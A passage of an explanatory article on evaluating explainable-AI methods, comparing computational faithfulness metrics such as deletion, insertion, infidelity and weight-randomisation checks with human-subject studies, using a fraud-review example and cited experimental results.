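# Evaluating explainable AI with functional tests and human studies in one protocol, and correcting for human bias

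## What explanations of AI models are and the ways they are tested

Explainable AI (XAI) is the branch of AI research that develops ways to explain to people why a model produced a particular output. These explanations can be scores, examples, rules or text. They are needed because some models are too complex to understand by inspection. A random forest combines the votes of many decision trees, and a deep neural network passes its input through millions or billions of learned numbers. Yet people often have to justify the output. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (Longo, Brcic and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a bank that must tell a customer why it turned down their loan.

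Researchers test explanations with functional tests and human-subject tests. A functional test scores an explanation by computation, without human participants. It usually measures correctness, which is how closely the explanation matches what drives the model (many papers call this faithfulness or fidelity). A human-subject test measures what people understand, predict, decide or report when they see an explanation. Each type of test covers only some of the steps between a model's output and a better decision.

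### Kinds of explanation

A fraud analyst at an online retailer is a good running example because two research teams have run experiments with real fraud analysts. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) describes a system in which a random forest gives each order a risk score from 0 to 1000. The system automatically approves orders below 500 and declines orders above 617, and analysts review most of those in between. The analyst sees the addresses, the items, the device and the card's history, then approves the order, declines it or escalates it to a senior colleague. In the last stage of the experiment, the same analysts also saw an explanation of each score, which can be pictured as a bar chart of the six features with the largest influence, in red if they raised the score and in green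 if they lowered it.

Such a chart is a feature attribution, an explanation that scores each part of the input by its influence on the output. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) counts feature attributions among the most common kinds of explanation. Two common methods for producing them are LIME and SHAP. LIME makes thousands of altered copies of the order, records the model's score for each, and fits a simple model to the results. The simple model's weights become the bars. SHAP resets features to a baseline value in many combinations and averages the difference each feature makes.

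Suppose, in an invented example, that only two features matter and an ordinary order scores 480. A shipping address that does not match the billing address raises the score to 500, a brand-new card raises it to 490, and the two together raise it to 540. The mismatch therefore adds 20 points if it comes first and 50 if it comes after the new card, so SHAP gives it the average, a bar of 35. The new card adds 10 or 40 and gets a bar of 25. The bars sum to 60, the gap between 480 and 540. With more features, SHAP averages over every sequence in which they could come, or approximates that average.

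*CoAX* (2026) distinguishes signed attribution from plain feature importance, which keeps only the scores that support the prediction and sets the rest to zero. An analyst using plain feature importance would not see the green bars, which show what counted in the customer's favour.

A counterfactual explanation names a change that would have altered the output, for example that if the addresses had matched, the score would have been 490 and the order would have gone through. An example-based explanation shows the order beside similar past orders. A text explanation gives the reasons in sentences, and language models now write many of these. *ContextualSHAP* (2025) adds such text to SHAP charts. In an earlier survey by the same team, users rated a chart with a ChatGPT summary as easier to understand than a chart alone, and the bare output came last. These ratings measure how clear the explanations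 felt to users and don't show whether users understood the model.

### From the model to the decision

Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021), in *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?*, set out a model of how explanations are supposed to work. A method supplies information, the information improves someone's understanding, and the understanding serves whatever goal that person had, with the context affecting each step. *Unifying VXAI* (2025) draws attention to an earlier division, between generating true facts about the model and a person's interpretation of those facts. For the fraud analyst, then, four things have to go right:

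1. Correctness: the bars match what drove the model's score.
2. Reading: the analyst takes the bars to mean what the method's designers meant by them.
3. Understanding: the analyst knows more about how the model behaves, beyond this one order.
4. Decision: the analyst makes better choices, or equally good ones in less time.

An end-to-end protocol is a fixed sequence of tests that covers this whole chain. It must include all four because any one can fail when the others do not.

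An incorrect chart can still seem to work. The model might really react to the type of device while the chart shows the address mismatch. If fraudsters who use that device also tend to ship to odd addresses, the analyst will read the chart as intended, predict the model's scores fairly well and catch more fraud. The error will stay hidden until the device and odd addresses stop occurring together. Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, applied three methods to the same fraud model. The lists from SHAP and from TreeInterpreter, a method for tree-based models, had only 53% of their features in common. Across all the transactions, LIME used just 34 of the 111 available features, against 89 for SHAP and 107 for TreeInterpreter. These differences give some reason to worry about incorrect charts in practice, but they do not prove any of the charts wrong, because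 the methods define influence differently. For example, a method called Occlusion-1 resets one feature at a time and leaves the rest unchanged. In the invented case it would give bars of 50 and 40 where SHAP gives 35 and 25, and both charts would be right by their own definitions.

This makes the explanations easy to misread. An analyst who sees SHAP's 35 may conclude that matching addresses would have lowered the score to 505, still in the review band, when it would have lowered it to 490, an automatic approval. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* (2024) presents results from the same two methods as percentage charts for healthcare. Only the Occlusion-1 percentages show how the risk would change if one feature changed. *SoK* (2022), a review of explainable machine learning in computer security, reports that LIME gave every feature a very low weight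 for almost all the network records in one test. An analyst might infer that similar records would get the same label, when the low weights reflected uncertainty about the prediction.

Some explanations leave out information needed to interpret them. Longo and colleagues describe a heat map that highlights a 20-year-old's teeth as the reason for the label "young adult" but doesn't show whether their whiteness or the smile mattered. People tend to fill such gaps. In the experiments of *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023), participants were good at reading what an explanation stated and poor at noticing what it left unspecified. Counterfactuals were harder for them to understand but misled them less. So a more readable chart is not necessarily safer. A misreading may not harm the decision, though, because the analyst who gets the 505 wrong has still learned that the address mismatch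 matters more than the new card.

An analyst can read an explanation correctly and still not understand the model. The six bars describe only one order, so the analyst may have no idea what the model would do with the next. The analyst's decision might still improve if a red bar prompts a check of the address, which turns out to be a freight depot. Asking people whether they understand is a weak check. Speith and Langer (2023), in *A New Perspective on Evaluation Methods for Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, describe an "illusion of understanding", in which participants report that they understand a system and then answer questions about it wrongly. A common alternative is forward simulation, in which a person predicts the model's output, whether or not that output is correct.

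Amarasinghe and colleagues provide the best evidence about the decision itself. Three professional analysts reviewed 500 transactions in each of seven conditions. Two conditions used placebo explanations, one listing random features and the other listing irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the transaction's timestamp. The main measure was percent dollar regret, the revenue lost through wrong decisions as a share of what perfect decisions would have earned.

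| What the analyst saw | Percent dollar regret | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|
| Transaction data only | 9.5 | 79.2 |
| Data and risk score | 8.9 | 51.3 |
| Score and SHAP | 9.7 | 67.3 |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0 | 65.6 |
| Score and LIME | 11.6 | 57.7 |
| Score and random features | 9.0 | 56.3 |
| Score and irrelevant features | 9.7 | 62.2 |

No explanation method changed regret significantly compared with the score alone, and the explanations as a group slowed the analysts down. They did raise confidence, with analysts saying they were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone and 36% with LIME. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the model had picked up the same signals the analysts already looked for, so even a correct and well-understood chart would have added little. That is plausible, but the experiment did not measure understanding, so it cannot show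 whether this is the reason or whether the analysts never understood the model. The comparison of times is also less reliable than the comparison of regret, because the SHAP condition came first among the explanations and the placebos came last, after the analysts had had plenty of practice.

According to Speith and Langer, tests that measure the outcome directly generally give little help in finding out why an explanation failed. They can also pass an explanation for a bad reason, such as when trust rises only because a chart makes the output look justified.

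### Three levels of evaluation

Most researchers in the field use a different scheme, which Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) proposed in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*. It sorts tests by who takes part and what they do.

Application-grounded evaluation puts real users on the real task or a close version of it, such as fraud analysts reviewing actual orders. It is slow and expensive, but it measures the outcome that matters. Doshi-Velez and Kim add a demanding baseline, which is how much explanations written by people help others do the same task. Few later studies seem to have used it. Human-grounded evaluation also uses people, usually lay participants, but simplifies the task. Participants might choose the better of two charts, predict the model's score, or work out what would have to change for the score to fall below 500. Functionally grounded evaluation involves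 no people and uses a formal property, such as the number of features in the chart, as a proxy, meaning a cheap measure used in place of the outcome that matters.

Doshi-Velez and Kim thought that last level was most appropriate once experiments with people had validated the type of model or the property in question. They made some allowance for immature methods and for cases where human experiments would be unethical. They also asked that a paper's claim match its test. For example, a claim to help fraud analysts would need to be tested with analysts, or at least with people doing similar work.

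The levels do not correspond exactly to the steps in the chain. An application-grounded study can measure decisions without measuring the steps before them, as the fraud experiment largely did. Speith and Langer sorted a sample of published methods by the step each one tests. The computational methods mostly tested the explanation itself, while the human ones mostly tested understanding and goals. None of the computational methods in the sample tested whether an explanation had met its user's goal.

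### How rarely researchers test explanations with people

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, worked with a librarian to search Scopus, a large database of research papers. They found 18,254 papers on explainable AI, but only 253 had terms in the title or abstract that suggested human evaluation. They read those and set aside 16 as off topic. Of the 237 papers left, they found that 128 (54%) contained some kind of human study. Those 128 are 0.7% of the original 18,254.

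The 0.7% is almost certainly too low. The search looked for "human" or "user" just before words such as "experiment", "test", "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview", but omitted "user study", probably the most common name for this kind of research. It also left out workshop papers. Reviews that started from smaller sets of papers give much higher figures. One cited by Suh and colleagues covered 300 papers from leading AI conferences and found that one in five had evaluated with users. In another, cited by Longo and colleagues, 36 of 127 papers on counterfactual explanations had a human evaluation. *On the Design and Evaluation of Human-Centered Explainable AI Systems* (Mangold, Zietz and colleagues, 2025) reports a review of 62 studies, 41% of which had no human evaluation. These reviews cover different parts of the field, and no single rate fits them all. Most papers in the two broader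 samples still had no human evaluation.

Existing studies vary widely in quality. Of the 128 papers, 13 did not report how many people took part, and several relied on two or three experts.

### Bias in participants and bias in researchers

"Human bias" means two different things in this literature, and they need different remedies.

Participants in human studies may be biased. They may show belief bias, answering from what they already believe instead of from the evidence, or automation bias, accepting a machine's advice without checking it enough. They may also prefer any explanation to none, an effect that *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) set out to demonstrate. Expertise may offer some protection against this preference. The fraud analysts rated the placebo explanations much lower than the real ones, although their decisions were about the same.

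The other is bias in the researchers, who choose the examples, the comparison, the participants and the measure. Suh and colleagues found papers that asked people to compare the new method with an obviously worse one, sometimes one with grammatical errors. Longo and colleagues repeat an old complaint about "the inmates running the asylum", which is that developers build explanations that make sense to other developers.

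Such choices can affect a study's results even when they are made in good faith. Jesus and colleagues rebalanced their transactions so that half were fraudulent, and they measured accuracy. Showing analysts the risk score cut their accuracy from 62% to 51%, and adding explanations brought it back to between 57% and 60%, a recovery too small to be statistically significant. Amarasinghe and colleagues ran a later study with the same merchant and the same three analysts, using the true fraud rate of 15%. The score raised accuracy from 77% to 82%, and explanations did not improve it further. They had also enlarged the samples and let analysts escalate, so the reversal can't be attributed to any one change. Accuracy was also a poor measure at the true fraud rate, because someone who approved every order would be right 85% of the time, more often than the analysts were in any condition, while letting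 all the fraud through. A no-explanation control, in which participants do the same task without an explanation, would not have exposed the problem, because the control group uses the same sample and measure.

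## The case for testing explanations without people

Functional tests have no participants, so participants' biases cannot affect them. The main argument for them, however, is that an explanation's correctness depends on whether it matches the model. For example, whether an address mismatch drove a fraud score depends on the calculation inside the random forest, and an analyst who approves of a chart explaining the score has not seen that calculation. The analyst's approval shows that the chart fits their beliefs about fraud. If the model actually relies on the type of device, a correct chart may look odd to the analyst and an incorrect one may look fine.

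Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) argue in *RISE*, a paper on explaining image classifiers, that no measure that depends on human judgement can establish whether an explanation is correct. A heat map colours each pixel by its influence on the model's output, and researchers often score it by whether it highlights the object that people have outlined. Suppose a model labels a photo "car" because of the road in it. A correct heat map would highlight the road, and would score lower because it missed the car.

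*Unifying VXAI* points out that a heat map may look odd because the model relies on the wrong thing or because the explanation misdescribes a sound model. A person looking at the heat map can't tell which. An incorrect explanation can also produce a sensible-looking heat map that makes a flawed model look sound.

These objections apply most strongly to ratings. Forward simulation is better evidence because people's answers are checked against the model's own outputs. But an incorrect chart can pass even that test, as in the earlier example of the device and the odd addresses.

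### Herman's argument

Herman (2017), in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, worried about how human testing affects a whole field over time. Herman calls an explanation descriptive if it matches the model as closely as its format, such as a decision tree, allows. A persuasive explanation gives up some of that match to suit the reader. This definition of persuasive covers many changes that most people would consider harmless, such as cutting a chart down to six bars.

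People understand and trust a model more readily when it agrees with what they expect, so when researchers score explanations with people, part of the score rewards agreement with expectations. If those expectations are wrong, at some point an explanation scores better by matching the user's mistake more closely and the model less. Journals and conferences mostly publish the methods with the best scores, and other researchers build on those. After several rounds, the surviving methods suit human expectations, and nobody knows how much correctness they lost. Herman calls this implicit human cognitive bias.

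Herman's position paper reports no experiment. Most papers on explanation methods contain no human evaluation, so published user studies probably aren't the main way persuasive methods get selected. Researchers could instead favour persuasive explanations when they judge methods by eye. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) note in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that visual appeal often guided the design of heat-map methods.

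One of Herman's two proposed remedies is to build and test explanations in two steps. Researchers first produce the most descriptive explanation they can, without simplifying it, and score it by computation. Then they adapt it to its readers and test that change with people. For example, they might fit a decision tree 40 levels deep and then cut it to 10. They can see how much correctness the cut loses if they repeat the correctness test on the shorter tree, which is the one users will see.

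The other remedy is to write the reader's expectations into the quantity that the explanation method minimises. Herman's example is "user conviction", a person's tendency to trust their own judgement over the explanation. It adds this term:

C × Σᵢ (uᵢ − eᵢ)²

Here C is the conviction, between 0 and 1, uᵢ is the output the user expects for case i, and eᵢ is the output the explanation predicts. Suppose an analyst expects fraud probabilities of 0.2 and 0.9 for two orders, and the explanation implies 0.6 and 0.9. The squared gaps sum to 0.16, so with C at 0.5 the term is 0.08. A method that minimises this term along with its error against the model will move the explanation towards the analyst's view, and will move it further for an analyst with higher conviction. This resembles the problem Herman set out to solve, except that the researcher now knows the size of the pull and can set it to zero.

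Herman admits that any expectation missing from the formula will still bias the result, that recording what users know takes a lot of resources and is never complete, and that optimising for several goals at once is hard. The two-step remedy avoids most of these difficulties and seems more practical.

### What the main metrics compute

The invented order from the previous section illustrates how the metrics work. It scores 540 with a mismatched address and a new card, 500 with only the mismatch, 490 with only the new card, and 480 with neither.

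The deletion metric removes features from the most to the least important, according to the explanation, and records the model's output after each removal. If the outputs are h₀, h₁, …, hₙ, the score is the area under the curve they form:

Deletion = (1/n) × Σₖ (hₖ + hₖ₊₁)/2, for k = 0 to n − 1

When features are removed by resetting them to their ordinary values, a smaller area is better, because removing the most important features first should make the output fall early. A chart that ranks the mismatch first produces outputs of 540, 490 and 480, for an area of 500. One that ranks the new card first does worse, with outputs of 540, 500 and 480 and an area of 505. Insertion starts with every feature at its ordinary value and adds the original values back. For insertion, a larger area is better, and the mismatch-first chart again does better, with 505 against 500 for the card-first chart.

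Petsiuk and colleagues proposed both metrics for images and used them to test their own method, RISE. RISE hides parts of an image with thousands of random masks, then averages the masks, weighting each by the model's output for the masked image. On a standard classifier, RISE scored 0.108 for deletion and 0.727 for insertion, while LIME scored 0.122 and 0.694.

Both curves depend only on the ranking of features. Infidelity, which *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists among the standard measures, also takes account of the size of the bars:

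Infidelity = average of (I·φ − [f(x) − f(x − I)])²

In this formula, φ is the list of scores in the explanation, f is the model, x is the input and I is a random change to it. I·φ is the fall in output that the explanation predicts, and the term in square brackets is the actual fall. If the test resets one feature at a time, the actual falls are 50 for the mismatch and 40 for the card. The Occlusion-1 chart has bars of 50 and 40, so its infidelity is 0. SHAP's bars of 35 and 25 are each off by 15, so its infidelity is 15² = 225.

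Max-sensitivity measures how far an explanation moves when the input barely changes:

Max-sensitivity = the largest ‖φ(x′) − φ(x)‖ for any x′ within distance r of x

Suppose the order total rises by a dollar and the score stays at 540, but the bars change from 35 and 25 to 20 and 40. The bars have moved a distance of √(15² + 15²), or about 21, and an analyst would have reason to distrust the chart. A low max-sensitivity proves little, though, because a chart that is the same for every order has a max-sensitivity of zero.

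Sparsity is usually a count of the features with a non-zero score, so it measures how much there is to read. It is a proxy for how easy an explanation is to understand, and it does not measure whether the explanation is correct.

Overlap metrics compare the highlighted part of the input with a region that is supposed to be the right answer. Intersection over union divides the area the two share by the total area they cover. If a heat map highlights 100 pixels, the true region has 80, and they share 60, the score is 60/120, or 0.5. The pointing game is a cruder metric that counts a hit when the highest-scoring pixel falls inside the region. Its score is hits/(hits + misses).

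Metrics that compare a heat map with a region drawn by people still depend on human judgement, because they test whether the map highlights what a person would. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (Akter, 2026) gives the example of a tumour scan classifier, which can be accurate without relying mainly on the tumour because the surrounding anatomy and the choice of image slices may also indicate the correct answer. A heat map that overlaps better with the tumour therefore does not prove that the model uses the tumour.

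### Randomising the model's weights

Adebayo and colleagues introduced a test that doesn't require knowing the correct explanation. They replaced a network's learned weights with random numbers and checked whether the explanation changed. This erases what the network learned, so an explanation that describes what it learned should look very different afterwards.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" randomised the weights of the image classifier Inception v3 in 17 stages, from the output layer down, and compared the heat map at each stage with the original. It also trained networks on shuffled labels until they had memorised over 95% of the labels, then compared their explanations with those from networks trained on the correct labels.

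Two methods passed: the plain gradient, which measures how much the output would respond to a tiny change in each pixel, and GradCAM, which works from the network's last convolutional layer. Guided Backpropagation failed, both alone and combined with GradCAM. It is a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals as they pass back through the network. The heat maps from both failed methods hardly changed even when every weight was random, and they closely resembled the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines in a picture without a trained model. Outlines tend to fall on the object, so a viewer can easily mistake them for an explanation of the model's output.

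Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, gave a mixed result. After several stages of randomisation, the outline of a bird was still visible and the sizes of the scores were still correlated with the originals. When the plus and minus signs were included, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. In the fraud chart, this would be like keeping the lengths of the bars but colouring them red or green at random.

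The failures depended partly on the task. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), Guided Backpropagation passed on images that contain two objects, only one of which determines the label. Researchers still use the original check, for example in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025). A method that fails it on a given task is a poor choice for debugging a model on that task. A pass is weak evidence because it shows only that the explanation depends on the weights in some way. A chart made by scrambling the weights would also pass.

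### How VXAI groups the metrics

The metrics above are a small sample. *Unifying VXAI*, whose literature search ended in January 2025, found 362 papers that proposed a metric or a variant of one, and merged more than 400 metrics into 41 groups. It classifies each group by the type of explanation its metrics suit, the property they measure, and how far they interfere with the model or the data.

| What the test needs | Number of groups | Example |
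|---|---|---|
| The explanation and the input | 13 | Number of features shown |
| The model's outputs or internal activity | 13 | Whether a simple stand-in model reproduces the outputs |
| Altered inputs | 7 | Deletion and insertion |
| An altered model | 6 | Weight randomisation |
| Special data or a special model with a known answer | 2 | Synthetic benchmarks |

The seven properties are conciseness, plausibility, coverage, correctness, stability under small input changes, consistency across repeated runs, and efficiency. Correctness has the most groups, with 18 measuring it directly and 3 in part. Plausibility is next with 12. Plausibility here means agreement with what people expect, so a purely computational test suite can still reward the persuasive qualities that worried Herman.

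Very few of the metrics have a threshold for a good score. The review recommends using several complementary metrics, varying their settings, and comparing the results with those of a random explanation. It also reports that 75 papers proposed some version of removing features in order of importance. The number of versions suggests that the details of the removal matter a good deal.

### Unnatural inputs and conflicting scores

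Removing features creates inputs unlike those the model was trained on. Halfway through a deletion test, a photo has grey holes in it. In the fraud model, giving a new card the age of an old one but leaving its purchase history empty might produce an order that no real customer could place. If the output then changes, the cause may be the missing information or the unfamiliar input. Qiu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI*, cite a classifier of handwritten digits that was 91% confident about an image of pure noise.

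Qiu and colleagues estimate how likely it is that each altered image could have come from the original data, and multiply the model's output by this "inlier score". The unaltered image gets a score of 1 and a fully grey one gets 0. An output of 0.9 on an image with a score of 0.3 counts as 0.27. This gives the least likely images less weight, but the score comes from another trained network, whose errors affect the metric. Another remedy is to retrain the model on data with the features missing. *Unifying VXAI* warns that retraining can change the model in uncontrolled ways, in which case the test no longer applies to the original model.

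The scores also depend on what replaces the hidden pixels. Petsiuk and colleagues found that when they revealed an oval patch of a photo on a plain background, the classifier might label it a balloon, so they started insertion from a blurred copy, which raised every method's score. For deletion they used a constant colour, because the classifier could often guess the content of small blurred patches. Both choices are sensible, but another team could reasonably make different ones and get different scores. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) reports scores under two kinds of replacement for this reason.

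Deletion and insertion can also favour different methods. According to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), deletion rewards heat maps with sharp peaks, while insertion rewards ones that spread out. For language models, *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) argues that the usual metrics can penalise an explanation because its scores lead the test to remove a different amount of information, and proposes a correction for that amount.

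Herman's point about publication also applies to computed scores. The method in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* produces its explanations by directly optimising the insertion and deletion areas. *Unifying VXAI* raises the general problem that a metric may stop being a reliable test once methods optimise for it.

Even a single formula can reverse its ranking of the same charts, for the same model, when the test resets features differently. With one-at-a-time resets, the Occlusion-1 chart of the invented order had an infidelity of 0 and the SHAP chart 225. If the test also resets both features together a third of the time, the true fall for those joint resets is 60. SHAP's bars predict exactly 60, while Occlusion-1's predict 90 and miss by 30. Averaged over the three kinds of reset, infidelity is 150 for SHAP and 300 for Occlusion-1.

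Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that correctness metrics can conflict in the same way. They built a model with four features and an output of 20, and compared three explanations of it. They used infidelity and two metrics that depend only on an explanation's top two features. Comprehensiveness is the fall in output when those two features are removed, and sufficiency is the fall when only those two remain.

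| Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation comes first on one metric, and Shanklin and colleagues do not attribute this to measurement error. A list of features can mean that the output depended on them, or that they would have been enough by themselves to produce it. One claim can be true while the other is false, so a tester has to decide which one the explanation makes.

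Their main example is the notice US lenders must send to people they refuse credit, which must state the principal reasons. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons by Shapley values, the averaging that SHAP uses. Suppose that a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but only in combination, while missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 into 2 and 2, so a notice with room for two reasons names the missed payments and the inquiries. But fixing either the short history or the heavy credit use would lower the score by 4, more than fixing either of the problems named. If the credit-use figure were a mistake, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it. Removing one feature at a time also fails in some cases. If an applicant has two problems and either is enough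 to trigger the same penalty, removing one doesn't change the score, so this method gives neither any weight.

Once someone has settled what an explanation claims, a computer can check the claim without asking anyone's opinion. But settling it depends on who will read the explanation and what they will do with it, so anyone who wants to keep people out of evaluation has to concede that people matter at this step.

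### Synthetic data with known answers

One reply to these problems is to build data in which removal is natural and the right answer is known. FunnyBirds, which Hesse and colleagues published in 2023, consists of artificial birds assembled from parts such as beaks, wings and tails. The combination of parts determines which of 50 classes a bird belongs to. When a tester removes a wing, the background behind it appears, so there is no replacement colour to choose. The training images include birds with missing parts, so a wingless bird is nothing strange to the model. The true importance of part j is the change its removal makes:

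gⱼ = f(x) − f(x without part j)

Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, extended this approach to black-and-white silhouettes, time series and tables. They made the time series by tracing each bird's outline and recording its distance from the centre. They then compared nine explanation methods with the true importances. One of their measures was a similarity score, Σⱼ min(eⱼ, gⱼ), where eⱼ is the importance the explanation gives to part j, gⱼ is that part's true importance, and a total of 1 is a perfect match.

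No method did well on every type of data. The best methods reached only 0.38 on silhouettes. RISE led on time series with 0.52, while KernelSHAP, a common way of approximating SHAP values, scored 0.007. The plain gradient scored 0.98 on tables, where LIME came last with 0.56.

A benchmark of this type can go wrong if the model does not use the features the benchmark's designers intended. Many earlier benchmarks for tabular data generate labels from a formula and take the formula's weights as the right answer. A model trained on those labels might reach high accuracy by using the features differently, and a correct explanation of it would then score poorly. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues avoid this by measuring gⱼ on the trained model itself, so their right answer holds whatever the model has learned. This includes their time-series model, which was far less accurate than the other two.

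However, gⱼ defines importance as the effect of removing one part at a time, as in Occlusion-1. For the invented order, gⱼ would be 50 and 40, so SHAP's chart would count as wrong. The test on tables lowers each feature by only one step out of a hundred. A gradient measures almost exactly the effect of such a small change, so its score of 0.98 follows largely from how the test defines the right answer. KernelSHAP and Integrated Gradients instead measured features against a value of zero, so their lower scores on tables do not show that they misdescribed the model.

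Synthetic benchmarks also test a method on a model built for the purpose. *Unifying VXAI* distinguishes these tests, which help researchers judge a method in general, from tests of an existing model and its actual explanations. A retailer that wants to know whether its analysts' charts are correct needs the second kind. In practice, it would mostly have to reset features of real orders, which still has the problems of unnatural inputs and choosing a replacement value.

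## The case for testing explanations by what people can do with them

Human-subject tests rest on the idea that an explanation is for someone and should be judged by what that person can do with it. In *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a survey of user studies, Ma (2024) argues that an explanation's effect depends on how its recipient interprets it, and recipients differ in knowledge, role and goals. Although the six-bar chart of a fraud score might help an analyst and mean nothing to the customer whose order the retailer declined, a functional test would give it the same score for both.

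A correct explanation can also be useless. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) points out that a model's raw weights are a perfectly correct account of it, but nobody can easily use them to predict what the model will do. Suh and colleagues compare an explanation to a signal, which the sender can't call successful without confirmation that someone received and understood it. They argue that expert help with the design can't replace this confirmation, because experts can vastly overestimate how well they understand methods they helped to build.

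People who hold this view still care about correctness. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) expect that testing what people can do with explanations will catch both incorrect and unreadable ones, since both leave people unable to predict the model. That is mostly right, but an incorrect chart can still pass the test, as the earlier case of the device and the odd addresses shows.

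### What each kind of test can show

| Test | What a fraud analyst would do | What a good result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | Predict the model's score for a new order | Some grasp of how the model behaves |
| Prediction after a change | Predict the score if the addresses had matched | A grasp of what one feature does |
| Fault detection | Notice that the model relies on something irrelevant | The explanation can expose a bad model |
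| Decision with AI advice | Approve or decline orders with the score and chart in view | Better decisions in that setting |
| Self-report | Rate the chart's clarity, or their own trust or satisfaction | How the explanation felt |

The main risk in forward simulation is leakage. If analysts can see the chart for the order whose score they are predicting, a row of red bars shows them that the score is high, and they can answer correctly without learning anything about the model. Researchers can avoid this by hiding explanations during the test, or reduce it by asking about a changed input.

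A fault-detection test needs a model with a known fault, and the explanation may hide the fault instead of exposing it. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) cites an experiment in which people trusted a biased model almost ten times more when shown misleading explanations than when shown truthful ones.

Self-reports are easy to collect, and whether people like an explanation matters because they may ignore one they dislike. But the illusion of understanding described earlier can distort these reports. *A qualitative field study on explainable AI for lay users* (2024) summarises a meta-analysis of 97 user studies, which found that explanations make people believe they understand a system better but have unclear effects on trust and satisfaction. Many of the papers that Suh and colleagues read only asked participants whether they thought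 the method was explainable, yes or no.

### Learning to predict an image classifier

Colin and colleagues' experiment is a good template for testing forward simulation. They gathered data from 1,150 crowd workers and, after screening, kept about 240 for each of three image tasks. Each participant studied 15 training images over three rounds. In each round, they saw five images with the model's labels, then predicted its labels for seven new ones.

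During training, a no-explanation control group saw only the images and labels. Six other groups also saw heat maps, with a different explanation method for each group. An uninformative control group saw maps that highlighted whatever stood out in the picture and had nothing to do with the model, to check whether people do better simply because a heat map makes them pay more attention. Each group had about 30 people, and nobody was in more than one. An earlier experiment had shown everyone the images first without explanations and then with them, so practice alone could have produced the improvement.

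Nobody saw heat maps during the tests, which rules out leakage. Participants could look back at the training images, so the result depended less on memory. The score compares accuracy with and without explanations after K training images:

Utility-K = (accuracy after training with explanations) / (accuracy after training without them)

On the first task, people who trained with GradCAM maps predicted 77.6% of the labels correctly after five images, compared with 55.7% for the no-explanation group. The ratio of the two, Utility-5, is 1.39. The ratios for the later sessions were 1.29 and 1.34. The overall Utility score is the area under the curve of these ratios, which here equals their average, 1.34.

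The first task used a model that told huskies and wolves apart by the background, such as snow or grass. The second used two families of leaves that differ in subtle details such as their veins. The third used kit foxes and red foxes, which the model often confused. In the first and third tasks, the model had misclassified half the images, so knowing the animals did not help.

| Heat map shown in training | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
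|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformative control | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| GradCAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Gradient × Input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |

*Significantly better than no explanation.

Explanations helped on two of the three tasks, and the best method changed with the task. The plain gradient helped little on the husky and wolf task but tied for first on the leaf task. Scores on the deletion metric did not predict which methods would help.

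Colin and colleagues suspect that heat maps failed on the foxes because they show where to look but not what matters there. A map that highlights a fox's ears doesn't show whether the model responds to their shape or their width. Heat maps also helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike, which supports this explanation. Fifteen training images may also have been too few for anyone to learn what this model was doing. The no-explanation group predicted only about 60% of the fox labels, when guessing would get 50%, and did no better in the last session than in the first.

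Colin and colleagues also conclude that a wrong explanation is worse than none. The uninformative maps scored below 1 on two tasks, but only slightly, and they scored above 1 on the leaf task.

### Predicting the AI and deciding with it

An analyst who can predict a model's output may still make poor decisions with its help. Buçinca and colleagues compared these two abilities using the same 24 photographs of meals. A simulated AI, set to be right 75% of the time, judged whether fat made up at least a given percentage of each meal's nutrients. Each judgement came with either four photos of similar meals or a list of the ingredients the AI had recognised.

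In the prediction experiment, 183 people saw the true fat content and predicted the AI's answer. Buçinca and colleagues call this a proxy task. In the decision experiment, 102 people judged the fat content themselves. Eighteen had no AI, 19 saw only its answers, and 65 saw its answers with explanations. The explanations used photos for half the meals and ingredients for the other half.

| Measure | Similar photos | Ingredient list |
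|---|---|---|
| Prediction: correct answers | 64% | 64% |
| Prediction: trust, out of 5 | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Prediction: participants who preferred it | 62% | 38% |
| Decision: correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Decision: correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Decision: trust, out of 5 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Decision: participants who preferred it | 37% | 63% |

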